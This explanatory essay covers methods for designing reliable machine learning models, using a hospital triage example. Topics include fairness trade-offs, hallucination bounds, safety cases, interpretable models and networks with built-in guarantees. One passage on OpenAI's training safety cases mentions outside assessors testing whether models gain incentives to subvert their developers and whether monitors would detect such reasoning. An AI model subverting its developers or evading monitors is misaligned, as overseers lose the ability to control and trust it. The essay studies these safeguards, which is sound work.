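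These results concern the worst case. No method is fast on every model unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which most computer scientists doubt. Particular models may still be easy. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that the best solvers for one large family of NP-hard problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware. One of their examples is choosing the best few inputs for a linear prediction. This problem is NP-hard, with 2ᵖ subsets to consider for p inputs, but researchers in 2016 found provably best answers with hundreds of inputs and sometimes a few thousand.

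Someone who designs a model from scratch has a further advantage, which is that they can choose a model that is easy to check. Suppose 100 yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before. The distribution of the third is

P(x₃) = Σ P(x₃ | x₂) Σ P(x₂ | x₁) P(x₁)

where the outer sum is over x₂ and the inner one over x₁. Each further variable adds four multiplications, so reaching the hundredth takes about 400, while summing the full joint distribution would take about 10³⁰ terms. For graphical models in general, Peharz explains, the cost grows exponentially with the tree-width, which measures roughly how far the network of variables is from being a tree. Probabilistic circuits use other structural rules to keep such sums cheap.

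Structure can also reduce the computation a proof needs. Suppose the triage model sends a patient home only when the estimated risk is below some threshold, and its design ensures that the estimate never falls as the temperature rises. The hospital can then check the first requirement by running the model once, with a positive test and the lowest temperature that counts as a fever. If the model doesn't send that patient home, it won't send home anyone with a positive test and a higher temperature. But a restricted family of models may not contain an accurate one, and few real diseases behave like a chain.

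### Fairness criteria can exclude one another

A hospital can also ask for things that no model can deliver together. For example, it might reasonably want three measures of the triage model's performance to be equal for older and younger patients: the false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of patients with the disease whom the model misses; the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease; and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags.

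Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that has the disease. In a group of N patients, the model correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N. These make up a share PPV of everyone it flags, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N healthy patients gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in a 2017 paper on risk scores for criminal defendants. It implies that two groups with the same PPV and FNR but different base rates must have different false positive rates. Suppose the disease affects half of the older patients and a fifth of the younger ones, and the model has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups.

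| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Healthy patients | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A healthy older patient is four times as likely as a healthy younger one to get a false alarm. More data or a better training method would not remove the conflict, because the identity holds for any set of predictions. Vidal and Ferry also say that fairness criteria are sometimes incompatible.

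The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the model never raises a false alarm. It is small when the base rates are close. With base rates of 0.20 and 0.22, the false positive rates are 5.0 and 5.6 per cent, a difference that many hospitals would accept. A more accurate model also reduces the difference. If the PPV in the original example rises to 0.95, the false positive rates fall to about 4 and 1 per cent. When the difference is still too large, someone has to decide which criterion to relax, and the identity does not determine which. In triage, a missed disease usually does more harm than a false alarm, so the hospital would probably keep the false negative rates equal and let the false positive rates differ.

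### Language models and unavoidable errors

A related conflict affects language models. Pretraining, the first stage of their training, produces a base model by fitting a probability distribution to a large body of text. Users want the model never to state a falsehood, but *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that fitting the text closely can conflict with this goal, even if every training document is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know".

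Birthdays show where the conflict comes from. Suppose 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this share estimates the chance that the next birthday from the same source belongs to someone not in that text. If a model matches the source, about 20 per cent of the birthdays it states will therefore be for people missing from its data. It can't work out these dates from a pattern, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so a base model should get roughly 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, or more.

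The general bound compares writing with a simpler task, telling valid texts from erroneous ones. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones. A test for this task consists half of valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half of random errors. The language model can take the test if it accepts a text whenever it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. Then

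err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the chance that the model generates an error, and err_c is its error rate on the test. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof treats the errors that the model accepts separately from those it rejects. The model gives each error it accepts a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates these errors at least as often as they turn up among random errors. It also rejects some valid texts, and it generates rejected texts as often as they occur in the training distribution, up to a difference of δ. Few of the rejected texts it generates can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid texts and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are errors, and adding them to the accepted errors gives the bound.

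Kalai and colleagues call a model calibrated when its δ is small. They show that pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. A hospital wants a different kind of calibration, which concerns how often diagnoses are right.

The result assumes that the training texts contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the correct answers are random, so no pattern could reveal a missing answer. Real training text does contain errors, which would probably make the model worse. The 20 per cent figure is an approximation, because the full theorem subtracts corrections that depend on the number of training examples. Even with δ at zero, these reduce the guaranteed minimum to about 8 per cent with a million examples and 18 per cent with 100 million.

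The bound's most important limit is that it applies only to models that fit their training distribution. Kalai and colleagues show that not all language models must hallucinate by describing a system that has a database of questions and a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This system makes no errors and has a large δ. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* also argues that errors are avoidable because a model can abstain.

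Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration is what makes models hallucinate. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under assumptions from Kalai and Vempala's earlier work, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Once it innovates, more training data alone can't remove the errors. But one of these assumptions is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic. A model that has learned to add can tell that 4,317 + 2,856 is 7,173 and not 7,174, even if that sum is missing from its training data. The result is therefore much stronger for facts that a model has to look up than for those it can work out.

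Other researchers have used computability theory to prove that every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that proof but show that enough good data can make the probability of those inputs negligible. This doesn't refute the birthday result, because the data are not sufficient if someone's birthday appears only in one obituary that isn't in the training data.

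Companies train base models further, partly to reduce such errors, so the bound doesn't explain why finished products still make them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cause is the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The models then gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct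 ones, so a developer who selects models by accuracy would reject the remedy.

One proposal is to state the penalty for errors in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and an abstention scores zero, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. Someone still has to choose t, and the right value differs between a pub quiz question and a question about a drug dose.

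### Requirements without a formal statement

Many requirements are harder to write down than a penalty. The hospital's first requirement is never to send home a patient with a positive test and a fever, but whoever programs it has to define each term. A fever might start at 37.8 °C or 38 °C, and a patient who has just taken paracetamol may have a normal temperature. The test result may be unclear. A patient who leaves with an appointment for the next morning may or may not count as sent home. A proof can cover any version of the requirement, but the staff who agreed on the wording may disagree about which version they meant.

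The purpose of the whole system, to see the most urgent patients first, is much harder to formalise. Suppose two patients may have the same disease. Anna is young and has a 60 per cent chance of having it. If she does, an hour's wait raises her risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. Bert is old and has only a 10 per cent chance, but if he has the disease, the same wait raises his risk by 2 points.

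Ranking patients by the probability of disease puts Anna first. Ranking them by the extra risk of death from waiting puts Bert first, because his extra risk is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 percentage points and hers is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. If Anna could expect another 60 years of life and Bert another 10, ranking by expected years lost would put Anna first again, with 0.036 years against 0.02. A developer could build a reliable model for any of these rules, but choosing between them is an ethical question about how much age should count that patient data can't settle.

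Even robustness, which has a standard formal definition, often lacks a good definition for a particular task. A temperature change of 0.1 °C is easy to define, but a harmless rewording of a question, or a change to a photograph that doesn't affect what it shows, is much harder to define. Researchers often limit how much each pixel may change, but moving a striped shirt slightly to the left can alter many pixels a great deal without changing anything that matters. A network can therefore pass a test based on the pixel limit and still fail when the shirt is moved. The value of an answer is also hard to define. Kalai and colleagues describe it as subjective and dependent on context, since an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. They note that OpenAI specifies only a ranking, with a correct answer above no answer and a wrong answer last.

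Developers sometimes try to avoid the problem by training a second model on people's judgements and using it as the specification. But the second model can also be wrong about what people want. If it is, a proof that the first model meets the specification doesn't show that the first model does what people want.

A partial specification can be useful. Even without a complete theory of good triage, the hospital can rule out a few recommendations that every doctor would call dangerous. It can also try a formal rule on past cases before building anything, and show the surprising results to the staff. If they had ranked by probability alone, a case like Bert's might have changed their minds.

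### What a developer has to supply

A general method therefore has to start from more than data. For the triage model, the developer would have to ask the hospital what doctors know about the disease, how future patients might differ from past ones, what the staff mean by a fever, and which fairness criterion matters most when the base rates differ. The developer would then have to choose a family of models in which the necessary sums and proofs are feasible, and check that the family contains a model accurate enough to use. If no such model exists, a good method should make that clear before anyone spends months on training.

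The method could still be general in the way that structural engineering is. Engineers use the same principles for a footbridge and a railway bridge, but they need to know the load, the ground and the materials before they can design either one.

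## What would a design methodology consist of?

A design methodology would specify what developers should decide, in what order, and what evidence they should collect before moving to the next decision. Statisticians, safety engineers, machine learning researchers and AI companies have all proposed such procedures, but none covers the whole design process. Some start from the data, some from the harm a system could do, and others from the mathematical form of the model.

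### The Bayesian workflow

In the 1970s, the statistician George Box described modelling as a loop in which a scientist builds a model, fits it to data, looks for where it fails, and revises it. David Blei later called this "Box's loop". It resembles the trial and error of ordinary machine learning. The main difference is that the scientist writes down a complete account of how the data might have arisen, then criticises its assumptions one at a time instead of comparing overall scores.

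In *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), Andrew Gelman and nine colleagues expand this loop into a detailed procedure. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantities before seeing the data, and combines it with the data to give an updated distribution, the posterior. The developer begins with a simple model and simulates data from the prior to check whether they look plausible. The developer also simulates data from known parameter values and checks that fitting the model recovers those values. After fitting the model to the real data, the developer compares those data with data simulated from the fitted model, varies the assumptions to see how much the conclusions change, and extends the model where it fits badly.

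Simulating from the prior can catch mistakes that are hard to see in the code. Suppose the triage model's developers don't know how common the disease D is. They give the log-odds of its rate p, log(p/(1 − p)), a bell-curve prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. This prior implies a 65 per cent chance that the rate is below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent, even though it looks suitably vague. With a standard deviation of 1.5, that chance falls to about 0.2 per cent.

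Someone still has to decide what counts as implausible, and statisticians usually do so by looking at plots. In *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026) tried to automate these decisions by turning the advice in *Statistical Rethinking*, a widely used textbook, into 17 properties, each with a pass-or-fail test. One of the tests catches the mistake in the example above. They tried the tests on 59 models from universities and industry, and found realistic uses for all 17. The tests for 14 of the properties can in theory give different verdicts when rerun, because the tests or the models involve random sampling, but most tests were stable in practice.

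The researchers left out checks that depended on subjective judgement and that they couldn't turn into a decision rule. The 17 tests are therefore mainly useful for catching known kinds of mistake. A triage model could pass all of them and still lack an important variable, such as whether the patient has just taken paracetamol.

### Safety cases

Safety engineers start from the harm a system could do and set out their argument that it is safe in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties this argument to deployment in a given context. Regulations and standards for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases. The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a procedure for producing a safety case for a machine learning component.

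*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the six stages of its methodology with the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs.

1. Engineers work out from the hazards what the component must do. It must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the video frames in which one stands on the car's path within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 per cent of frames.

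2. They translate these requirements into measures that suit a machine learning model. Here, the model must score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, a standard measure for object detectors, and must keep that score in stated amounts of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.

3. They state what the data must be like, collect them, and check that they are relevant, accurate, complete and balanced.

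4. They train the model and record the reasons for their choices.

5. People working independently of the developers verify the model, including on difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. They may also prove some properties.

6. Engineers test the model on the car's own hardware, where it may store its weights less precisely, and monitor it in use.

Each stage comes with a template for part of the argument, and engineers may have to return to an earlier stage after a bad result. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

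The second stage is probably the hardest to get right. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors in one number, so a detector could reach 0.90 by doing very well on two and badly on the third. AMLAS requires engineers to justify the threshold, but Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise measures among their open questions. A team that applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis, also had the most trouble with the first two stages. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what counted as an unsafe treatment.

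Even a careful list of hazards can be incomplete. After a prostate cancer system went into clinical use, its users found a hazard that the designers had missed. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team then reconsidered the original hazard analysis, as AMLAS recommends.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a similar procedure called learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data cover them, and verify the trained model both before and after converting it to run on the aircraft's equipment. EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not systems that act on their own. Like AMLAS, it specifies what evidence developers need and leaves the choice of model largely to them.

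On 28 September 2026, the day it announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The training team writes the safety case, which covers how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A member of another team then writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause all the affected runs.

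The dissent report and the veto could make the review much tougher than an ordinary release meeting. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, not a model's use inside or outside the company. They are therefore narrower than a safety case in Feakins and colleagues' sense, which concerns deployment in a particular context. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The company said in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it had introduced safety cases.

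The people with a veto work for the company that wants to release the model. OpenAI has partly addressed this conflict of interest by signing agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo will test specific claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish anything it knows only from conversations with employees. While thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors, he argues that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

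### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should choose the model much earlier. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues for models whose reasoning people can follow, such as short lists of rules or points scores. Many developers instead train a complicated model and add a second program to explain its decisions. Rudin objects that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, because if it were always right, the developer could use it instead of the original model.

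One of her examples is a list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used and whose formula is secret.

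Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. A great many different models often have nearly the same accuracy on the same data, and a large and varied set of models probably includes a simple one. D'Amour and colleagues worried about this same set, F*, because training may pick a bad member of it. Rudin proposes searching the set for a model that people can check.

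Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a readable model for predicting pneumonia deaths assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A triage model that learned this pattern could send asthma patients home. The mistake would have improved the model's score on an ordinary test, but doctors who could see the effect of asthma in the model could remove it.

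People disagree about accuracy mostly because they have different kinds of data in mind. Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities such as age, test results and previous illnesses. A single pixel means very little, so a short rule about pixels is unlikely to recognise a bird. Rudin and her colleagues have built networks that compare parts of a photograph with typical examples, and these identified bird species with an accuracy within a few percentage points of ordinary networks. Nobody has built a readable model that can do what a large language model does.

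Readability also doesn't guarantee that people will notice errors. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, volunteers used models to estimate the prices of New York flats. Those who could see how a simple model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in. For triage with a dozen inputs, it still makes sense to try a readable model first and measure how much accuracy is lost, if any, but someone has to check the model specifically for effects like that of asthma.

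### Deriving a model from its task

Some researchers want to derive the form of a model from a mathematical statement of its task. For example, *Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures* (Gavranović et al., 2024) proposes using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how maps fit together, to connect the constraints a network should satisfy with its implementation.

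Lists are one of the simpler cases. Suppose the triage model has to summarise a patient's temperature readings, however many there are. Any list is either empty or consists of one reading a followed by the rest of the list, so the developer can define the summary f by two equations:

f(empty) = b

f(a, rest) = g(a, f(rest))

If g is a small neural network, these equations describe a recurrent network, which uses the same weights at every step. This architecture follows from the structure of a list, so the developer didn't have to find it by trial and error. The same theory covers equivariant networks, whose outputs change in a fixed way when someone rotates or rearranges the input.

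The equations specify how the parts fit together but don't determine g. A recurrent network can satisfy them exactly and still give every feverish patient a low risk. So far, the theory has mostly explained architectures that people had already invented. The 2024 work is a position paper without experiments on reliability. The theory's most useful contribution to a design method is probably the habit of stating a structure before choosing a network.

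Researchers who work on tractable models start from the questions that the model will have to answer. Vergari, Peharz and Choi (2022), in *Probabilistic Circuits*, give three examples: the probability of a treatment for a patient with missing records, the fairness of a prediction when a protected attribute changes, and whether anyone can certify that no adversarial example exists. They write each question as a mathematical expression. For fairness, it is a difference between two averages:

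E[f₀(X) | S = 0] − E[f₁(X) | S = 1]

S is the protected attribute, such as which of two age groups a patient is in. X is the other readings, and f₀ and f₁ are the model's predictions for the two groups. Calculating the averages exactly means summing over every combination of readings, which is impractical for most large models. The developer therefore chooses a model whose structure makes that sum quick to compute.

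Different questions require different structural rules, so the model may not be able to answer the fairness question efficiently if a developer adds it after training. This is a strong reason to write down the questions first, but the hospital still has to decide which ones matter.

Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, is another principled rule, but it solves a different problem. Developers usually have to find a good step size for training by experiment, and one that works for a small network may fail for a larger one. Each unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs. If training moves each weight by η in a direction that suits the current example, the sum can change by about nη. Widening a layer from 256 to 4,096 units therefore makes the change 16 times as large, which can ruin training. To counter this, μP divides the step size for such layers by 16 when training with Adam, a very common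 method.

Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had used μP to tune a model with 40 million parameters and transfer the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7 per cent as much compute as training it. μP shows that theory can replace some expensive guesswork. It makes training stable and predictable, but it doesn't prevent a model from learning false relationships, such as that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

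### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, combines a mathematical world model, a specification and a verifier into a procedure for much more powerful systems. People write the world model, including what they are uncertain about, and specify which effects are acceptable. An AI system then searches for a plan or program that meets the specification and produces a proof that it does, which the verifier checks.

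The proposal relies on the fact that checking a proof can be far easier than finding it. Suppose a controller has to keep a machine near a target temperature. The temperature can't drift away if some measure of its distance from the target falls at every step, whatever state the machine is in. An AI system can find this measure, called a Lyapunov function, and a small program can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI system.

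Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that such proofs will not provide strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof is about symbols, and applies to patients or cities only if the world model describes them well enough. Dickson doubts that anybody will soon have such models for things as complicated as the human body, or the measurements needed to use them. Supporters can reply that a world model may allow for a wide range of possibilities, which makes it more likely to be true but makes useful proofs harder. For example, a triage specification might limit the chance that a patient sent home will die within a day. If the world model allows the disease to develop at any speed, the only policy that provably meets the limit may be to send nobody home.

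The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) with £59 million of funding. Dalrymple launched it, and the aim in its original thesis in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Another aim was to build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

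In version 2 of that thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, reported that the programme had decided to move £18 million from fine-tuning machine learning models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. General AI systems had improved faster than the programme expected, so there was less reason to train specialised ones. She also wrote that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems such as energy grids and turned to cybersecurity first.

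The programme now concentrates on verifying what AI produces, especially software. This is more manageable because a computer program is already a formal object. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core. Its developers proved it correct, and it withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. Such proofs have taken people an enormous amount of work, but AI agents might do much of it.

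At the hospital, an agent could then write the triage software and prove that it never sends home a patient with a positive test and a fever. The agent could be unreliable, since the proof would expose its mistakes. But the proof wouldn't show that the model's estimates of disease are any good. Ammann lists triage among the healthcare systems the programme would like to be able to model. She also acknowledges that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check carefully.

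### Five steps for the triage model

These proposals differ in emphasis, but they suggest five steps: specify the requirements, choose a structure, compose the parts, measure the result, and have somebody else check it. The triage model is small enough that we can try most of these steps on paper.

The developers first turn the hospital's wording into numbers. They agree with the staff that a fever means 38 °C or more. Under the second requirement, a change of 0.1 °C may move the probability of D by at most one percentage point. A probability changes at most a quarter as much as its log-odds, so an extra degree may change the log-odds by no more than 0.4.

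Next, they choose a structure. Because the temperature is often missing, they need a joint distribution, and the simplest reasonable one is

P(D, T, F) = P(D) P(T | D) P(F | D)

The model assumes that the test result and the temperature are unrelated among patients with the disease and among those without it. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have the disease. The test is positive for 80 per cent of them and for 10 per cent of the others. Temperatures follow a bell curve with an average of 38 °C in patients with the disease and 37 °C in the rest, and a standard deviation of 0.8 °C in both groups.

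In this model, an extra degree raises the log-odds by (38 − 37)/0.8², or about 1.56, which is almost four times the limit. A change of 0.1 °C can move the probability by up to 3.9 points. Training can't fix this, because temperature is that informative about the disease. The hospital could make the model ignore most of that information, but it asked for the limit only because thermometers are inaccurate. The hospital would probably do better to take each temperature twice and accept a limit of four points.

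Composing the parts reveals a different problem. When the temperature is missing and the test is positive, the probability of disease is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47

This meets the fourth requirement. But the same model gives such a patient a 29 per cent chance of having a fever, assuming that staff don't skip temperatures for a reason. As before, an output filter that acts only on a recorded fever would miss these patients. The developers can fix this with a stricter rule that the software never sends home a patient with a positive test unless somebody has measured a temperature below 38 °C. They can prove that the software follows this rule even when readings are missing, although a faulty thermometer could still cause it to send home a patient with a fever.

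To test the model, the developers simulate patients from it and check that training on the simulated data recovers the parameter values they used. They then try the model on real records, including some from another hospital, and apply conformal prediction to a fresh sample of diagnosed patients to set the 90 per cent guarantee. They also train a flexible network on the same records. If the network does much better, the model's simple structure is probably missing something, such as a tendency for older patients to have lower temperatures.

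Finally, somebody outside the team repeats the calculations, tests the software with blank and impossible readings, and writes the strongest case against using it. The hospital decides in advance when it would stop using the software, such as after a month in which the reported sets contain the right answer for fewer than 85 per cent of patients. The hospital has to choose that threshold by judgement, as it did the definition of a fever.

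No published study appears to show that this whole procedure produces more reliable models than ordinary practice. The evidence for AMLAS consists mainly of case studies, and Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating it. Rudin compares the accuracy of particular kinds of model, and OpenAI's guidelines are too new to have a track record. In a fair trial, researchers would give several teams the same patient records, requirements and budget, and ask half of them to follow the five steps. The researchers would then count how often each team's model broke the requirements at a hospital whose data none of the teams had seen.

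## Which properties can be built into a neural network?

A developer can choose a neural network's structure so that certain properties hold whatever weights training produces. This works well for three properties. In an equivariant network, transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way. In a monotone network, raising a chosen input never lowers the output. In a network with bounded sensitivity, a small change in the input can't change the output much. For most other properties, the developer has to train the network first and then try to prove that the property holds, which takes more computation and may fail.

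### Equivariance

Suppose a network outlines tumours in a scan. If the same tumour appears two centimetres further left, the outline should move two centimetres left and keep its shape. A network f is equivariant to a transformation g, such as this shift, if

f(g(x)) = g(f(x))

for every input x. Convolutional networks achieve this by using the same weights at every position. In one dimension, a layer might compute

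yᵢ = a xᵢ + b xᵢ₋₁

with the same a and b for every i. If a = 1 and b = −1, the layer turns the signal 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 into 0, 0, 5, −5, 0. Moving the 5 in the input one place to the right also moves the 5 and the −5 in the output one place to the right. This would be true for any a and b, so training can't break the property, although the edges of an image need special treatment. A layer with a separate weight for every pair of positions would need 25 weights for these five values, and it would have to learn the same pattern again in each place. A classifier usually needs invariance, which means that the output stays the same when the input moves. Averaging over all positions in the last layer provides that.

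The usual alternative is data augmentation, or training an ordinary network on shifted, rotated or stretched copies of the examples. This encourages equivariance but doesn't guarantee it. In *SEIS* (2026), augmentation raised an equivariance score in the deeper layers of a standard image classifier from about 0.45 to about 0.62. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) found that, even without augmentation, convolutional networks trained on simulated fluid flow came closer to rotational equivariance as the number of examples grew.

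Building equivariance into a network doesn't always make it more accurate. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) cites one earlier study that found no advantage for equivariant networks in classifying images, and another in which they did much better than augmented networks at labelling the parts of spherical images. In the second study, making the augmented networks larger and giving them more data helped, but they still did worse. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) compared the two approaches at predicting properties of molecules. The equivariant network improved faster as the training data grew, but the augmented one was sometimes more accurate when data were scarce. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) notes that equivariance requires mathematics that may not exist for a given transformation, and generally needs more computation when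 the network runs.

The developer also has to choose the right symmetry. If a network gives the same output for a chest X-ray and its mirror image, it cannot detect that a patient's heart is on the wrong side.

### Monotonicity

Suppose the hospital's doctors are sure that a higher temperature never makes the disease less likely. The developers can build this into the triage model by restricting the signs of some weights. Let F be the temperature and A the patient's age, and let each unit in the first layer compute

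h = max(0, wF + vA + c)

The network's score is a weighted sum of these units. If w is zero or positive in every unit, a rise in F can't lower any h. If the weights in the sum are also zero or positive, a rise in F can't lower the score either. The same argument works for any number of layers. The weight v on age can have either sign, because the requirement only concerns temperature. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) describes a simple way to train such a network, by resetting any negative weight to zero, or to a random number near zero, after each update.

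This construction rules out more than it needs to. A network with non-negative weights and ReLU units is convex, as *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) points out, which means that its slope can only stay the same or increase. Suppose the log-odds of the disease rise by 1 between 37 °C and 38 °C and then level off. This relationship is monotone, but no convex function fits it well. The value of a convex function at 38 °C is at most the average of its values at 37 °C and 39 °C. If the network's error at each of these three temperatures is at most e, then

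1 − e ≤ (e + 1 + e) / 2

so e is at least 0.25, however large the network is. The function max(0, F − 37) − max(0, F − 38) fits all three points exactly and never falls, but it contains a negative weight.

*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) removes this limitation by alternating ReLU with its reflection, min(0, z). In the example, 1 + min(0, max(0, F − 37) − 1) rises by 1 and then levels off, using only positive weights. With at least four layers, networks of this kind can approximate any monotone function as closely as the developer likes. However, *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) shows that monotone networks can require many more units than unrestricted ones to approximate the same monotone function.

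No version of the method can represent a non-monotone relationship. *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (2022) gives the example of XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If a disease typically makes exactly one of two blood tests positive, a network that must be monotone in both tests can't give patients with two positive results a lower risk than patients with one. The doctors therefore need to be right about the direction of each effect before the developers build it in.

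### Bounded sensitivity

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

The bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a chain of layers, multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound for the whole network. With twenty layers, a constant of 2 per layer gives a bound of 2²⁰, about a million, which is too large to be useful, while a constant of 1 gives a bound of 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, describes 1-Lipschitz layers as by far the most common choice.

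ReLU units are already 1-Lipschitz, but weight matrices may not be. A matrix's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it stretches any input. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without stretching it, so its constant is exactly 1, but ordinary training would soon make it stretch some inputs. Developers can add a penalty that pulls the weights back towards orthogonality, but this keeps them only approximately orthogonal. A stricter method computes the matrix from other parameters in a way that always makes it orthogonal. For example, the matrix with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ) is a rotation for every value of θ, so training can adjust θ freely. The same method works for larger matrices, but with a more complicated formula.

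A 1-Lipschitz classifier can certify its own answers. Suppose it gives one score to each possible label, and somebody changes the input by a distance d. The top label's score changes by a and another label's score changes by b. Because the network is 1-Lipschitz, a² + b² ≤ d². The difference between the two scores changes by a − b, and

(a − b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)² ≤ 2d²

so the difference changes by at most √2 × d. The label can't change until this difference reaches zero. If the margin between the top score and the runner-up is m, the label therefore stays the same for every change smaller than

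r = m / √2

A margin of 0.4 gives a certified radius of 0.283. Running the classifier once gives the margin, so the certificate costs almost nothing.

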